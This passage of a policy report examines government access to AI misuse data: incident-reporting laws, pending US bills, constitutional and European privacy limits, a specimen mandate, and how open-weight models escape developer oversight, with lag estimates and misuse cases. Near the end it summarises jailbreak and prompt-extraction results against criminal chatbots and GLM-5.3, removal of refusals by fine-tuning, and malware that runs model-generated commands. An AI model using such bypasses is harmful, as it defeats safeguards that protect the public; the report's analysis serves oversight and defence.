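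If the company first reported on 6 March, its next update would be due by 3 April. Banning the accounts may not resolve the incident, because the Code also expects the company to reduce any related systemic risk, for instance by fixing the weakness that let the gang get its code. If the company had not signed the Code, it would have to report without undue delay. If its app counts as a hosting service, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act could separately require it to tell the French police promptly, because the crime threatens people's lives.

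The company does not have to report the attack in California, New York or Illinois, because one death and €30 million in damage are far below the threshold and the gang directed the attack. The company may still tell the police, and while patients are in danger, the emergency exception in US privacy law would probably let it hand over the gang's conversations.

The state laws would, however, require a report if the gang launched an agent and left it to work alone, and more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured. If the developer knew all this on 1 March, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If patients were still in imminent danger, it would also have to alert an appropriate authority by 2 March. If the gang instead supervised each step, the state laws would again require no report, even with the same number of victims, a difference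 that is hard to justify from the patients' point of view.

China's measures do not apply if the company offers no service there. If the gang had used a public chatbot in mainland China, the chatbot's provider would have to act against the accounts, keep the records and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline.

If the gang had downloaded an open-weight model instead, the developer would have no accounts to ban and might learn of the attack only when a security firm found traces of the model in the malware. If the developer had signed the Code and the model posed systemic risk, the five days would start then. The state laws would apply the same high threshold, and Article 14 would not apply to a Chinese developer that had only published the weights.

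The table sets out the duties under each law. The New York and Illinois rows show the position from January 2027.

| Law | Who must comply | Look | Record | Report | Give access | Maximum penalty | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk, currently above 10^25 operations | Yes, for systemic risks; choice of methods | Incident documents for 5 years under the Code | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days for signatories; others without undue delay | Information the Commission needs to check compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same duties, except protecting weights already published |
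| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Only as the company's framework promises | No duty to keep conversations | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | Developer has the same duties; hosts and people who modify the model normally have none |
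| New York, RAISE Act | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | As California | As California, but within 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | As California | $1 million, then $3 million | As California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As California, from 2028 | As California; audit reports kept while the model is deployed plus 5 years | As New York | As California, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | As California |
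| China, interim measures | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Not expressly | Records of users' illegal activity; no period set | Any illegal activity discovered; no deadline | Data needed for official inspections | Mostly set by other laws; suspension of service possible | No duty for weights released abroad; public services in mainland China must comply |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | External auditor, but no legal duty | None | No legal duty |

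## Designing a government data-access mandate

Under the laws in the previous section, governments will receive reports of rare disasters and, in Illinois, an annual audit, but no regular data on how people misuse models. A legislature that wants this data has to decide what to collect, who should receive it, what triggers a transfer, which legal process applies and when the recipient must delete it.

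### What a government could learn from each level of data

The least intrusive data are totals by type of misuse. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for figures on declined requests and closed accounts, to measure the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. A regulator might learn that one company closed 3,000 accounts for fraud last quarter while another closed none. To compare the two, it would also need to know how much traffic each company scanned and how many flags reviewers confirmed, as with published case counts. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse may give companies a reason to detect less of it.

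A case summary describes one operation without naming its users or quoting their conversations. If three developers each report a fake brokerage with the same web address, the recipient can tell that one fraud ring is using all three models. The recipient can also learn which safeguards failed, but it has to trust each company's account.

Flagged records include the conversations and account details behind a case. Police could use them to identify the ring's members, and a regulator could use them to check whether the company had banned the right people. But in the earlier worked example, human reviewers received about 10,900 conversations, of which only about 940 were harmful. A government that received all of these conversations would hold nearly 10,000 harmless ones, many from novelists, security staff and others whose work resembles misuse.

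A government with access to raw conversations could look for misuse that the company had missed, but reading a random sample would rarely find the most serious cases. If one conversation in a million is seriously harmful, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. To find those cases, the government would have to run its own classifiers over the whole archive, which would mean scanning every user's private conversations.

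| Level of data | What a government could learn | What it still could not learn | Whose privacy is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by type of misuse | Trends and differences in enforcement | Who the offenders are; how much misuse companies miss | Almost nobody's, if very small totals are left out |
| Case summaries | Methods, failed safeguards, links between companies | Whether the company's account is accurate | Few people's, if summaries omit identities |
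| Flagged records | Identities, evidence, some mistaken bans | Misuse that nobody flagged | Suspects and people flagged by mistake |
| Raw conversations | Some misuse that the company missed | What users did with the answers | Every user's |

### Recipients, triggers, legal process and deletion

Totals can go to a statistics office or a regulator, whose staff have no reason to investigate individuals. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Case summaries are more useful to a technical office that can warn other developers. Flagged records may contain evidence of a crime, so they belong with the police, but only after a judge approves the request. An intelligence agency may have more expertise than any of these, but it works largely in secret, so users would struggle to find out what it did with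 their conversations.

Totals are best reported on fixed dates, so that the company can't choose a flattering moment. Case summaries need to be triggered by an event, such as a reviewer confirming misuse. A government can also ask for data when it has a question. Stein and colleagues note that this works only if officials know enough to make a targeted request. They recommend that officials request one kind of data at a time, analyse it and judge its usefulness before deciding what to request next.

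A written demand should be enough to obtain totals if the company can contest it. In a comparable case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect a hotel's guest register without first giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Conversations call for a warrant, which a judge issues only on evidence that a search will probably find proof of a crime.

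Deletion rules have to bind the government office that receives the data as well as the company. Otherwise the company could delete a conversation after 30 days while the office kept a copy indefinitely. The office can safely keep totals for decades, but it should delete case summaries once they are too old to help anyone recognise an operation.

### Testing a model and seeing how people use it

Some proposals would give the government access to the model itself but no information about its users. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require the provider of a frontier model to give a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A provider that failed to do so could be fined at least $100,000 a day. King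 & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the government could not veto the release or force the company to fix a weakness. It contrasts the bill with the White House's Executive Order 14409, under which companies may volunteer models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

NSA testers could use this access to find out whether a model can write working ransomware. They would not learn who later asked for it, because the access does not include prompts, answers or accounts. Usage data might show that 40 people asked for ransomware and received none, but not whether a more skilled attacker could have obtained it.

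Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, finds the same gap in the access companies give researchers. Many companies let outsiders test a chatbot for harmful answers, but in 2024 none let them see how people used it. He describes how Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections shortly after a study found that leading chatbots often gave false voting information. Without usage data, nobody outside Google could judge whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful facts it withheld.

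### Access for researchers

Nicholas proposes three ways to close the gap. Users could donate their own chat histories, companies could publish statistics on use in sensitive fields such as health care, or companies could let researchers analyse chat logs directly. Donation raises the fewest privacy concerns, but the people who donate may not be typical users. That makes donation nearly useless for studying misuse, because criminals such as fraud rings will not donate their chats. Published statistics would include these users' chats, but the company chooses the method and could pick one that makes it look good.

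Direct access is therefore the most promising of these for studying misuse, and also the most dangerous to privacy. Researchers could work in a "clean room", a controlled system where they can analyse the logs but not take them away. Differential privacy would add random noise to the results so that they revealed little about any one person. A company could also run the researchers' queries itself. Nicholas doubts that such techniques reduce the risk enough in every case, and he recommends pilot programmes before anything larger. He leaves open-weight models out of his proposals because there may be no central company that can monitor them.

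Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers a legal route to company data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to the national regulator where the service is established, and the regulator checks their independence, funding, data security and need for the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the researchers must publish the results free of charge. The Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

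Article 40 is a good model for the vetting, but it may not cover most chatbot conversations. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private chat does not do. A chatbot's web search is more likely to qualify as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. Even if Article 40 covers those searches, it may not cover other uses of the same chatbot, such as polishing a letter.

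### Adverse-event reporting on the medical model

Medical regulators can learn about harm without reading everyone's records. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting for AI the reporting systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for drugs and medical devices. Device manufacturers must report serious harm, while doctors and patients may report what they notice. The agency then looks for patterns that no single hospital could see, and can warn doctors or recall the product.

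Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems in medicine, transport and digital security. They conclude that AI developers should at first have to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and that anyone should be able to report lesser ones voluntarily. Broad criteria tend to overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, while voluntary systems receive too few. Aviation reduces the second problem by having pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and by giving those who report some immunity from the aviation regulator's penalties.

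Daniel Ho, one of the paper's authors, has also urged lawmakers to combine such reports with tests before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes him as calling those tests "important" but "not enough".

Medical adverse-event reporting is a less useful precedent for AI misuse than for AI errors. A patient with an unexpected rash has reason to tell her doctor, who knows which drug she took. A fraud victim usually does not know that an AI model wrote the letters she received, and the fraudster wants to hide it. Reporting misuse also means accusing someone, which is not true of reporting a patient's faulty pacemaker. Adverse-event systems therefore provide good rules for deadlines and severity but little guidance on protecting the person described in a report.

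### Bills before the US Congress

Several pending bills would give the federal government information about AI models, though most would reveal little about ordinary misuse.

| Bill | What the government would receive | When | Would it cover the five-person fraud ring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 | Access to the model; voluntary incident reports | 21 days before release; reports at any time | Perhaps, if someone chose to report it |
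| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | Reports of dangerous capabilities, model behaviour, stolen weights and some near misses | Within 7 days | No |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094 | Disclosures about training and testing, which the public would also see | Under rules still to be written | No |

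Reporting to the incident database in Warner's bill would be voluntary. The database would accept reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, and officials would have to record whether misuse contributed to an incident.

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. It recognises much the same four kinds of incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a customer's misuse would again normally count only if a catastrophic risk materialised. The bill's text also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill would require little detail in incident reports and give officials no power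 to demand documents afterwards. The commentary favours the aviation system, in which a confidential office collects reports and a separate board with subpoena power investigates crashes.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes subpoena power, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. It also requires developers to report some near misses, in which luck rather than their safeguards averted the harm. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave a user a workable plan for a biological weapon if only the user's lack of laboratory skill prevented an attack.

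A report under Moran's bill must include any known or suspected "threat actor", and the Commerce Department could pass it to the police and intelligence agencies. The bill stops governments from using the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty, but sets no similar limit on using the report against the user. This gets the priorities wrong, because the developer has lawyers and chose to release the model, while a user wrongly flagged by a classifier may never learn that the report exists.

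The transparency bill concerns how companies build and test models (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Another bill would require incident reports and the technical means to shut a model down (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The industry group NetChoice objected that the data-sharing duties in one bipartisan proposal could expose trade secrets and private records (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

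None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's had little chance of passing by then. Senate leaders have separately discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions, which might include evidence about their monitoring. But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described that plan as unlikely to succeed, because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were adequate.

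### What child-abuse reports and bank reports have produced

Two large US programmes already require private companies to tell the government about suspected crimes. One of them, under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for it. The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because companies were allowed to combine related reports.

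These reports have led to the rescue of children and to many arrests, but their number is a poor measure of their usefulness. In a 2024 study of the tipline, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the police could not keep up and had trouble telling urgent reports from trivial ones. The study cited estimates that 5% to 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. The law lets companies decide what to include, and they often left out details that investigators needed. A misuse mandate should therefore specify what each report must contain, or officials may receive thousands that they cannot use.

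The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 went further by requiring banks to keep records as well as file reports. Banks must identify customers, keep specified records for later investigations, and report cash transactions above $10,000. Since the 1990s they have also had to report suspicious activity. In fiscal year 2023, financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

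Investigators value being able to search banks' suspicious activity reports years later, but few reports prompt an immediate response. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because police can search the database without contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful. Still, a bank faces penalties for failing to report and has legal protection when it reports an innocent customer, so filing is usually the safer choice. AI companies with the same incentives would respond the same way.

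Some of the reporting triggers in both programmes are also clearer than those of a misuse duty would be. A clerk can tell whether a deposit exceeds $10,000, and software can recognise a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint, but an AI company has to interpret what a user wrote.

### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a developer scans conversations on its own initiative, officials may generally look at what it found without a warrant. De Mello Barreto explains that appeal courts have upheld the child-abuse reporting law for this reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the court observed that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers remain free not to look.

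The doctrine covers only what the company has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to open them, although other appeals courts have reached the opposite result in similar cases. A classifier's output about a conversation is much less certain than a match with a known image. A law requiring companies to give officials flagged conversations that no employee had read would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge.

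A law that compelled companies to scan would face a more basic problem, because the companies would be searching on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable because they served rail safety. But companies required to scan every chatbot conversation would be searching millions of people whom nobody suspects, and would see far more intimate material than a drug test reveals.

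The government could reply that users gave up their privacy when they sent their prompts to a company. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily share with others. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

Later cases have weakened that argument for digital data. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for records of where a mobile phone had been, even though the phone company held them. De Mello Barreto tests chatbot records against three factors from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid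 creating them. Conversations can be more revealing than locations, and chatbots have an enormous number of users. The third factor is weaker because people still choose to type a prompt, but it will matter more as employers and software makers build AI into tools that people can't avoid.

An email company only carries a message to someone else, but a chatbot's operator receives the prompt and answers it, much as the bank in *Miller* took part in its customers' transactions. A court could use that difference to allow access without a warrant. Even so, a legislature that wants its mandate to survive a court challenge should assume that courts will protect conversations.

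A duty to keep records falls between reporting and scanning. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records banks kept. But the Court did not decide the customers' challenge to reports on domestic cash transactions, because none of them had shown that they made a transaction large enough to be reported. De Mello Barreto thinks a duty to record all AI conversations would be constitutionally suspect even though the bank rules survived. A duty to preserve records of a few confirmed cases of misuse would be much easier to defend.

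Congress would also have to amend the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of a communication's "contents." The Act defines contents to include the communication's substance or meaning, so even a summary without quotations may count as contents.

### European privacy limits

European courts have been stricter than American ones about compelled storage. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations for six months to two years, though not of what people said. Later judgments allow broad storage of these records in limited circumstances, such as a serious and present threat to national security. A duty to keep every prompt would be harder to justify, because it would store what users wrote. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that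 a Russian law requiring messaging services to store all users' messages, and help the authorities decrypt them, violated the right to private life.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to hand over personal data when the law of the EU or a member state requires it. That law must serve a public interest and be proportionate to it, and it must meet stricter conditions for data on matters such as health and religion, which people often discuss with chatbots. A US mandate would not satisfy this rule for users in Europe. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order is not enough on its own to justify sending it Europeans' personal data, and normally must be based on an international agreement. A narrow US mandate should therefore exclude European users' conversations or obtain them through existing treaties on police cooperation.

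### A specimen mandate

The draft below is an illustration that no one has introduced as a bill. It borrows safeguards from de Mello Barreto, including a short list of dangers, a ban on bulk transfers, and limits on how officials may use the data. It takes a narrow starting point and an expiry date from Gailmard and colleagues.

| Field | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent misuse that could kill many people or disable critical infrastructure |
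| Who must comply | Any company that processes prompts for a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including a cloud company that resells it |
| Duty to search | None, but the company must publish which kinds of misuse it looks for and what share of its traffic it does not scan |
| Totals | Every three months, for each type of misuse: accounts flagged, reviewed, confirmed, banned and restored on appeal |
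| Case summaries | Due seven days after a human reviewer confirms that a user sought substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Contents of a summary | The user's method, the model, any safeguard that failed, and technical details that help others recognise the operation; no names or quotations |
| Flagged records | The company preserves the records behind each summary for one year; police need a warrant to see them |
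| Other conversations | No access under this mandate |
| Recipient | A civilian technical office in the Commerce Department with no police or intelligence role; it publishes the totals and may warn other companies |
| Checks | The office may open test accounts and then inspect how the company handled them |
| Limits on use | Officials may use the data only for the stated purpose; courts exclude them from other cases against the user, who may sue over unlawful sharing |
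| Deletion | The office deletes summaries after three years; police delete conversations when the case ends, unless a court orders otherwise |
| Penalties | For missing or false filings, but not for honestly failing to detect misuse |
| Expiry | After five years, unless Congress renews the law following an independent review |

The fraud ring would appear in the totals but would not get a case summary. The Tumbler Ridge account would not get a case summary either, because emergency disclosure to the police deals with threats of that kind. An attempt to plan an attack on the power grid would require a summary even if the user never got beyond planning.

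### How the specimen could fail

*Companies stop looking.* The specimen doesn't require scanning, so a company could avoid writing summaries by never reviewing an account. The totals would show this, and the test accounts proposed earlier would measure it. If one company's reviewers examined 20 of the office's 50 test accounts, its true review rate for such accounts would probably be between about 26% and 55%. If a rival examined only two of 50, the difference would be far too large to blame on chance. Publishing both results would put pressure on the rival without requiring it to search anyone's conversations.

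Companies could still adopt designs that hide conversations from their own staff, such as the encrypted services described earlier. The specimen law would reveal how much traffic they leave unscanned but would not forbid these designs. If a provider never held the conversation, investigators would have to direct a warrant to the customer, who may be the offender. A stricter law could ban such designs for the most dangerous models, but businesses would lose real protection for their data, and the ban would come close to compelled scanning.

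*Companies over-report to protect themselves.* In the earlier example, a duty to report every flag from the first classifier would produce about a million reports. A duty to report everything that reached a human reviewer would produce 10,900, and a duty to report only confirmed misuse about 940. The specimen requires reports only of confirmed misuse and doesn't punish honest misses, so companies have less reason to over-report. Reviewers may still confirm doubtful cases to protect themselves. The office should therefore publish the share of each company's summaries that it judged unfounded, for example because they reported virologists simply for asking about gain-of-function research.

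*Officials use the data for something else.* Summaries without names are of little use to an immigration officer or a tax inspector, and the warrant rule keeps conversations out of the office's files. These protections are stronger than those in Moran's bill, but a later Congress could remove them, and the history of the Bank Secrecy Act gives good reason to worry that one would. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money, so inflation alone has exposed many more people to reporting. Congress and the Treasury later added a requirement to report suspicious activity. An expiry date would at least force lawmakers to defend any expansion in a public vote.

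*Users move to models that nobody monitors.* The operator of the chikungunya platform already used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and an access mandate for closed models would not have stopped him. Honest users might leave too if they thought the government was reading their chats, which is another reason to exclude ordinary conversations. The specimen would still catch offenders who need the strongest closed models and those who are careless, as the platform's developers were when they used Claude for their own work, but it would catch fewer as open-weight models improve. Duties on the companies that host those models (covered in a later section) could recover some of the lost information, but not from people who run a model on their own machines. The independent review should therefore compare the best open-weight models with the closed models under the mandate.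 If offenders can get the same help from a model they download, Congress would have little reason to renew the case summaries.

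## Why the developer loses sight of a model once its weights are downloaded

A data-access mandate can only collect records that somebody holds. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer receives no records of what they do. It also loses most of its ways to act on misuse that others report.

### From identifying a user to recalling a model

Suppose the fraud ring downloads a model and runs it in its flat. The developer doesn't know who the five people are, because they never opened an account with it. One of them may have had to register with the download site, but he can copy the files onto a drive for the others.

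The developer also has no logs. The model runs on the computer's own processor, so the prompts and answers don't have to cross the internet. If the ring's software saves the conversations, the ring can delete them.

A developer can publish a classifier alongside its weights, as Meta has with Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. An honest firm may switch it on to protect its customers, but the ring has no reason to. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's built-in refusals by training it further.

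The developer of an open-weight model can't ban someone who has downloaded it, because there is no account to close and the model can run without the developer's permission. The developer also can't force users to adopt a correction. When Anthropic improves a classifier on its own servers, the change applies to every later request those servers handle. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it.

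Finally, a developer can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can publish the weights again. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta never regained control of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that developers cannot recall or contain a model once they have released it.

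Many honest users want a model that its developer cannot monitor or control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on patients' notes without sending the notes to another company, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model while the hospital depends on it.

The largest open models are harder to run privately, though. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even stored compactly, at half a byte each, these would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what a top consumer graphics card holds. Many people who want such a model will therefore rent it from a hosting provider, which could log and classify their requests and ban users who misuse it. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card are more than good enough to write letters about a fake brokerage. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025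 that they matched the best models of a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

### What the developer still knows

A developer that also offers its open-weight model through its own app or API can monitor use there as it would for a closed model. But that use is poor evidence of how people use downloaded copies, because people who want to hide what they are doing have the most reason to run their own.

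Licence terms can help a developer identify some of the larger users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that host the model for others to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot should know who they are. Products that exceed a certain number of users or amount of revenue must also display Moonshot's branding. Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, and a fraud ring would ignore both.

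Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model. Reuters learned of the tool from the researchers' own academic papers. Meta had no usage records that could have revealed it. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that licences offer little protection.

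Developers can also see download counts, usually on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. Özcan and colleagues reported that in July 2025 the site hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and that five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This suggests that new models spread quickly, but download counts don't show how much people use them.

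According to its documentation, Hugging Face counts requests for certain small files, usually a model's configuration file, rather than completed transfers of the weights. A software team whose automatic tests request that file 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month, even if nobody used the model. A hosting provider might download the weights once and serve 50,000 customers. If the fraud ring got its copy from a friend, it would add nothing to the count. Modified versions that other people publish are counted separately, and none of these counts records what anyone used the model for.

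### How far open models trail closed ones

The loss of oversight matters most for dangerous capabilities that only the newest models have. If open models are four months behind, a developer that starts monitoring a new capability has about four months before people can get a similar one from an open model, whose use the developer cannot monitor.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. It used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch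 AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

Even that estimate may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The index also leaves out models that developers of closed models have built but not released.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The paper covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

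AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI's headline gap of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model. In its tests of models from 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

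AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The results came too early to show how quickly open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, and two groups have estimated its lag on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an earlier estimate by the firm Lyptus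 Research. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figures.

| Estimate | Open models and skills covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, many benchmarks | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general, offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months on short tasks; just under 7 on simulated networks |
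| NIST, 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best US open model | 177 days |

NIST's and Barry's estimates of the lag for the same model differ by two or three months, so a one-month change between two reports may reflect only a different method. The lag also grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind.

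Open models seem to do relatively worse on long attacks than on short tasks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, describes a smaller difference in tests by the evaluation company Vals, where a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of its objectives on simulated networks and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. In the harder of two scenarios, which required crossing from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27.

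### Documented misuse and how it came to light

Outsiders discover misuse of open-weight models mainly from what offenders leave behind, such as malware, advertisements and forum posts.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware named LameHug, which it attributed with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. Officials had received it in emails that appeared to come from a ministry. LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. The model's commands collected details about the computer and copied documents.

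CERT-UA could identify the model because the malware contained the instructions and the address of the service it called, Hugging Face, which was running the model on its own servers. Hugging Face could have had records of the requests, but Alibaba had no part in them. Malware that uses a large model will often have to call a remote server, because the model is too big to send to a victim's computer unnoticed. If the attackers run that server themselves, neither the developer nor a hosting provider will have records of the requests.

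A month later, the security firm ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Researchers at New York University then said they had built it as an academic prototype. PromptLock is therefore evidence that such ransomware can work, but it isn't a case of criminal misuse.

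Criminals also sell chatbots to other criminals. In July 2023, the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on a hacking forum that reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Other sellers later reused the name. In 2025, researchers at Cato Networks accessed two newer versions through the messaging app Telegram and got them to output their hidden instructions. One appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other appeared to send its requests to Grok, where xAI could have monitored them. A criminal chatbot with its own brand therefore doesn't necessarily run on an open model.

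State hackers use open models for more routine work. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do mundane tasks and develop malware. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups had used, but said that DeepSeek's were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise. The increase may also have had other causes, such as new orders or more staff, so it doesn't measure what the models contributed.

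The largest documented harm may come from image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts confirmed that thousands of the images, though not all, were illegal. They also learned from the offenders' discussions that offenders preferred open models, which can be run offline. An offender who made such images but never posted them would have gone unnoticed.

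The release of GLM-5.3 should have tested how much harm a capable open model does. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

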